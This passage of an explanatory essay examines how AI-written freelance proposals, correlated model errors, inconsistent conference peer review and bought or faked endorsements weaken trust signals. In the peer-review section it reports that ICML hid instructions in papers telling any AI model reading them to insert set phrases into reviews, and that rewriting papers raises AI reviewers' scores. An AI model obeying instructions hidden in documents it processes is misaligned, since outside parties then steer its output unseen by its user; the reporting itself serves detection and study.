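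The study used Freelancer.com's internal records for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. The jobs drew 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. Each application consisted of a price and a short written proposal. The records also show when a worker opened the job description and when they applied, which gives a rough measure of effort.

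To measure the signal, Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals on nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job description. Answers about how well a proposal fitted the job counted double, and scores ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other. Proposals copied from a worker's own earlier ones received no credit for fitting the job.

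Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, workers typically spent a minute or two on an application. A job attracted 29 applications on average and paid the winner about $113, so a typical application was worth less than $4 to the person sending it. Even that little time helped distinguish stronger workers from weaker ones. The same worker wrote better-fitting proposals when spending longer on them, and workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A proposal one standard deviation better helped a worker get hired as much as cutting their price by $26.

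By the spring of 2024 that figure had fallen to about $15. In April 2023 Freelancer.com had introduced a button that wrote proposals automatically. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that took longer scored lower. High scores no longer predicted that a worker would do the job well.

To find out who lost, Galdin and Silbert built a model in Spence's style, in which able workers find it easier to write a good proposal. They estimated each worker's ability and cost of doing the job using data from before ChatGPT. Then they simulated the same market without informative proposals, so employers could judge workers only by price and public record. The table shows how the chance of being hired changed.

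| | Cheapest fifth of workers | Most expensive fifth of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Most able fifth | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Least able fifth | +13.8% | +38.6% |

The most able fifth of workers won 19% fewer jobs, and the least able fifth won 14% more. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost jobs when employers fell back on price. Wages fell by 5%. Employers as a group lost almost nothing, because lower prices made up for worse work.

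These losses come from a simulation in which proposals carry no information, while real employers still gave them some weight in 2024. Cui and colleagues studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs on the same site in the months around the launch of the writing tool. The link between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, but they found no change in total hiring or wages. Both studies show that the signal lost much of its value, but they differ on how soon, or how far, that affected pay.

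Most workers sent the AI draft with little or no editing, but spending longer on editing was still linked to a better chance of an offer. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer on editing, their chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. This may be partly because workers took more care over jobs that suited them.

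Employers responded by relying more on workers' records. The link between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply grew by 22%. This protects employers from polished letters but makes it harder to get a first job, which more applicants now need. In Galdin and Silbert's data, 71% of workers who applied before ChatGPT had never won a job on the site, compared with 84% of those who applied afterwards.

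## Relying on a few named judges

Employers who stopped trusting polished letters turned to workers' records. Readers can also turn to someone whose judgement they already know, such as a critic, a journal editor, a prize jury or an account on Digg's list of 1,000 people. Fake accounts have no say in these judgements, and the judges risk their reputations. A restaurant critic who praises bad restaurants for money may lose an audience that took twenty years to build.

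A few judges can review only a small share of what is available. A critic who reviews two restaurants a week covers about a hundred a year, in a city that may have ten thousand. Readers who rely on a few critics give up most of the coverage that star ratings offer, and each critic's mistakes affect them more.

### What a second and third judge add

Suppose a judge picks the better of two options 80% of the time. By the jury theorem's formula, matching that judge would take about 70 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time. Three such judges, voting independently and deciding by majority, would be right 89.6% of the time. This is the sum of the chance that all three are right ($0.8^3$, or 51.2%) and the chance that exactly two are ($3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2$, or 38.4%).

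The gain shrinks if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that in one case in ten something misleads all of them, such as a fashionable method or a forged document. If each judge is right 88.9% of the time in the other cases, each is still right 80% of the time overall. But the majority can't be right more than 90% of the time, however many judges vote. The last column of the table shows the results if the judges err independently but somebody has bribed one of them to always vote for the worse option.

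| Judges | Independent mistakes | Shared mistake in one case in ten | One judge bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 64.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 81.9% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 89.6% | 90.1% |

A panel of three with one bought member does worse than a single honest judge.

AI models make many of the same mistakes, and a panel of them can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap most among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so a panel of the best few models may also be one whose errors overlap most.

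### Two committees, the same papers

The best evidence on how far human experts agree comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Several reviewers score each submitted paper, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, recommends whether to accept it. Authors don't learn who the reviewers are, but the organisers do. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes how the 2014 organisers sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random, to two committees that worked separately. The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale without telling the committees, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

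| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

If the conference had used different reviewers, about half of its accepted papers would have been different. The slightly lower disagreement in 2021 is probably not an improvement, because it counts 118 papers withdrawn by their authors after seeing the reviews as agreements. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of submissions.

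The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The organisers later showed area chairs the other committee's reviews. In 48% of responses the chairs called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by the original decision, and in 7% they said the other committee had been right.

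Agreement would not prove that the judges were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by counting each paper's references. To check whether the 2014 reviewers had picked influential work, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, and the most cited of these had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones.

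That conclusion may be a little harsh, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Citations are also a count and have the same faults as other counts. But later studies found similar results. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) found a correlation between scores and citations of about 0.15 for 4,920 accepted papers at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, and about 0.1 at NeurIPS. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) found that authors' rankings of their own papers predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did.

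Reviewing has since become much harder to staff. By early November 2026, reviewers had written 125,048 reviews of 40,458 papers for ICLR 2027. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) estimate that this took about 188 working years, at three hours per review. They simulated the conference using each year's first-round scores, and defined a paper's quality as what many independent reviewers would agree on. In their simulation, a paper in the top tenth had a one in eight chance of rejection in 2023 and one in four in 2027. The accepted list became much worse between 2026 and 2027, mostly because the conference collected fewer reviews per paper and used a coarser scoring scale. Restoring the earlier number of reviews per paper would take about 50 more working years, and would raise the share of accepted papers that deserve their place only from 58.5%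 to 60.8%.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. This conflicts less with the findings of Arbuzov and colleagues than it seems to, because Huang used final scores, and they also found no trend in those. Reviewers' first impressions are getting less informative, but they still end up agreeing about as much as before.

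### Reviews that software wrote

Some reviewers now have a language model write their reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran the reviews for ICLR 2026 through a detector and classed 15,899 of them as entirely AI-written. Pangram sells the detector, but Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, got a similar result with their own. They classed about 20% of a sample of ICLR reviews from 2025 as AI-generated, and 12% of a sample from the journal *Nature Communications*. Their detector flagged almost no reviews from 2022 and 2023. An editor who receives an AI-written review still knows who is responsible for it, but the review may not reflect that person's judgement.

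In 2026 ICML, a third large machine learning conference, tested the effect of rules on AI use by randomly assigning some papers and reviewers to either a complete ban or a policy that allowed AI for understanding papers and polishing text. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found almost no effect on decisions, with 27.0% of papers accepted under the ban and 26.5% under the looser policy. An earlier study, cited in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), had linked receiving an AI-assisted review at ICLR 2024 to a 3.1-point higher chance of acceptance. The ICML experiment is better evidence about rules, but it cannot isolate the effect of AI use because many reviewers broke the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI.

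To catch reviewers who used AI despite the ban, ICML's organisers hid instructions in the papers that told any AI model reading the file to include two particular phrases in its review. This identified 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers, and ICML rejected 497 of their papers without review. The method caught only reviewers who gave the file to a model and pasted in its output, so it flagged just 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban.

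AI reviews may still be good reviews. Another conference, AAAI, added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers for its 2026 meeting, at a cost of less than a dollar each. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors and reviewers who answered a survey preferred these to human reviews on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors, but thought they made too much of minor issues. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid experts. A different AI model and a group of former journal editors, judging blind, both preferred the AI reviews, which made about a third as many incorrect claims.

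Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that AI models think alike, so one model's preference for another's review proves little. He adds that the editors had not read the papers as closely as a reviewer would, and that no study has tested AI reviews in normal journal practice, where authors must answer every point.

Similarity between reviews remains a problem even if each one is good. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. They also found that having a model rewrite a paper, without improving the science, raised its AI scores by 0.45 points on average. If every conference used the same few models, an author could test and revise a paper on those models before submitting, as sellers can with AI shopping assistants.

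### From citation counts back to judgement

Universities and funders have spent more than a decade trying to move from counts to judgement. Many had assessed researchers by their citations or by the *impact factor* of the journals they published in. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations in a year to its articles from the previous two years. It is a poor guide to any one article, because a few heavily cited papers can account for most of the average. In 2013 a group of editors and publishers issued the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), asking institutions not to use such journal measures when they hire, promote or fund people. More than 20,000 people and organisations have signed it.

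A 2022 European agreement goes further by committing its signatories, more than 700 organisations in the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), to assess research mainly through qualitative judgement, centred on peer review and supported by numbers.

Manipulation gave the reformers another argument. Researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi invented a scientist and bought 50 citations for $300. In 2024 two other researchers got a cat named Larry 132 citations on Google Scholar by uploading nonsense papers that cited Larry's own nonsense papers. This was a Sybil attack that used fake papers instead of fake accounts. Clarivate, which publishes the impact factor, left mathematics out of its 2023 list of highly cited researchers because a few extra citations can distort the rankings in a field where papers receive few. Named judges have also taken part in manipulation. In a 2012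 survey, about one in five researchers said that a journal editor had pressed them to add citations to the editor's journal.

In 2020 China's education and science ministries told universities to stop relying on paper counts and impact factors. The Wellcome Trust, a large British funder, began requiring the institutions it supports to commit to DORA's principles. In 2021 Utrecht University said it would drop the impact factor from hiring and promotion. Soon afterwards, 171 Dutch academics signed a letter warning that vaguer criteria would make decisions more arbitrary and could hurt young researchers competing abroad.

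They had a point, because judgement often favours insiders, while a citation count is at least the same whoever looks at it. In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold found that Sweden's Medical Research Council gave higher scores to applicants with ties to a committee member, even though that member took no part in scoring them. In a 2022 experiment, Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent the same finance paper to many reviewers under different names. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw the name of its Nobel laureate author, 48% of those who saw no name, and 65% of those who saw only the name of its little-known co-author.

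Dropping the impact factor also doesn't end counting if committees count papers at famous conferences instead. Cortes and Lawrence warn against this because of the inconsistency they found in conference reviewing. If a young researcher submits three papers that each have an even chance of acceptance, the chance that all three get in is one in eight, and so is the chance that none do.

### Buying, stealing and faking a judge's approval

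Companies pay well-known judges for their approval because one judge can influence many people at once. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Kim Kardashian had received $250,000 to promote a cryptocurrency on Instagram without disclosing the payment, and in 2022 Kardashian agreed to pay $1.26 million to settle the case. American and European rules require endorsers to disclose such payments, but many don't. When the European Commission and national authorities checked 576 influencers, they found that 97% posted commercial content but only 20% consistently labelled it as advertising.

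Disclosure can also backfire. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser, and paid some advisers more if the estimate was high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave more inflated advice than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough.

An attacker can also take over a judge's account. In July 2020, attackers tricked Twitter employees over the phone, gained access to the company's internal tools and posted a bitcoin scam from the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Apple and others. They collected about $118,000. In January 2024, somebody took control of the phone number linked to the SEC's X account and used the account to announce, falsely, that the agency had approved bitcoin funds. The price of bitcoin jumped before the agency corrected the post. Both attacks worked because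 followers could see which account had posted but not who controlled it.

Scammers can fake an endorsement without even using the endorser's account, by copying a famous person's face and voice with AI. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an 82-year-old retiree had lost more than $690,000 after watching fake videos of Elon Musk recommending an investment. Real researchers' names have also appeared on AI-generated articles they did not write, in documented cases noted by *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026).

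Judges can guard against fake endorsements by listing every real one on their own website or by attaching a digital signature that anyone can check. Readers who check can catch most fakes with either method, but most victims of these scams didn't check. Neither method helps when a judge has taken money for an endorsement.

### Few judges, much influence

A single respected judge can move prices across a market. The wine critic Robert Parker usually tasted new Bordeaux each spring, before producers set their prices. In 2003 he did not go, and his ratings appeared only after the prices were out. Héla Hadj Ali, Sébastien Lecocq and Michael Visser compared that year with others and estimated that his ratings added about €2.80 to the price of a bottle on average. Producers therefore had a reason to make wine that Parker would like, even if other drinkers wanted something else.

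Newcomers suffer if the judges never look at them. Judges cannot examine everything, and popularity is an easy way to choose what to examine. A publisher may check how many followers an author has, and a critic may review the restaurant with the longest queue. Digg's list came from patterns of follows on X. A reader who treats the judge's choice and the popularity count as separate evidence may then be counting the same evidence twice.

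Judges also follow one another, much as voters do when they can see earlier votes. In 2025, ICLR reviewers raised half of the scores that were more than 2.5 points below the paper's other scores, but lowered only one in twenty of those that were as far above. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated such changes without adding new information about the papers, reviewers agreed more, but the share of selected papers that deserved selection fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. The simulation doesn't model how real discussions can correct mistakes. Still, the correlation between the average scores of the two 2021 NeurIPS committees rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 after they discussed their papers.

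### Panels, blinding and published reasons

Drawing a new panel at random for each decision makes a panel harder to buy. If an attacker has bought five judges from a pool of 100, and those five are the fixed panel, the attacker decides every case. If the organisers instead draw five judges at random each time, bought judges form a majority in about one case in 1,700. Rotation also spreads influence and gives newcomers a chance with different judges. But somebody has to choose the 100, and a judge who serves once has less reputation to lose than a critic with a weekly column.

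The finance experiment suggests that hiding authors' names reduces the advantage of famous people, though reviewers can often find a draft of the paper online. Hiding judges' names protects the judges. In November 2025 a software flaw exposed the identities of ICLR's authors and reviewers, and ICLR learned that a dataset covering 10,000 submissions was circulating. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed, and some reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. According to the conference's own account, the organisers restored the earlier scores and assigned a new area chair to every paper. Naming judges publicly puts their reputations at stake, but it also makes them easier to bribe or threaten. Conferences compromise by letting organisers, but not authors, know who the reviewers are.

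Judges can also publish their reasons, so that readers can check the argument without trusting the judge. ICLR posts its reviews online, which let outsiders measure how much its reviewers disagree and how many use AI. A model can now write such reasons too, but readers can still check specific claims about a paper.

In 2023 the biology journal *eLife* took this approach further. It stopped accepting or rejecting papers after review and began publishing every paper it reviewed, together with the reviews and a short assessment by the editors. In late 2024 Clarivate decided to stop assigning *eLife* an impact factor, which gave authors at universities that still use the number a reason to publish elsewhere.
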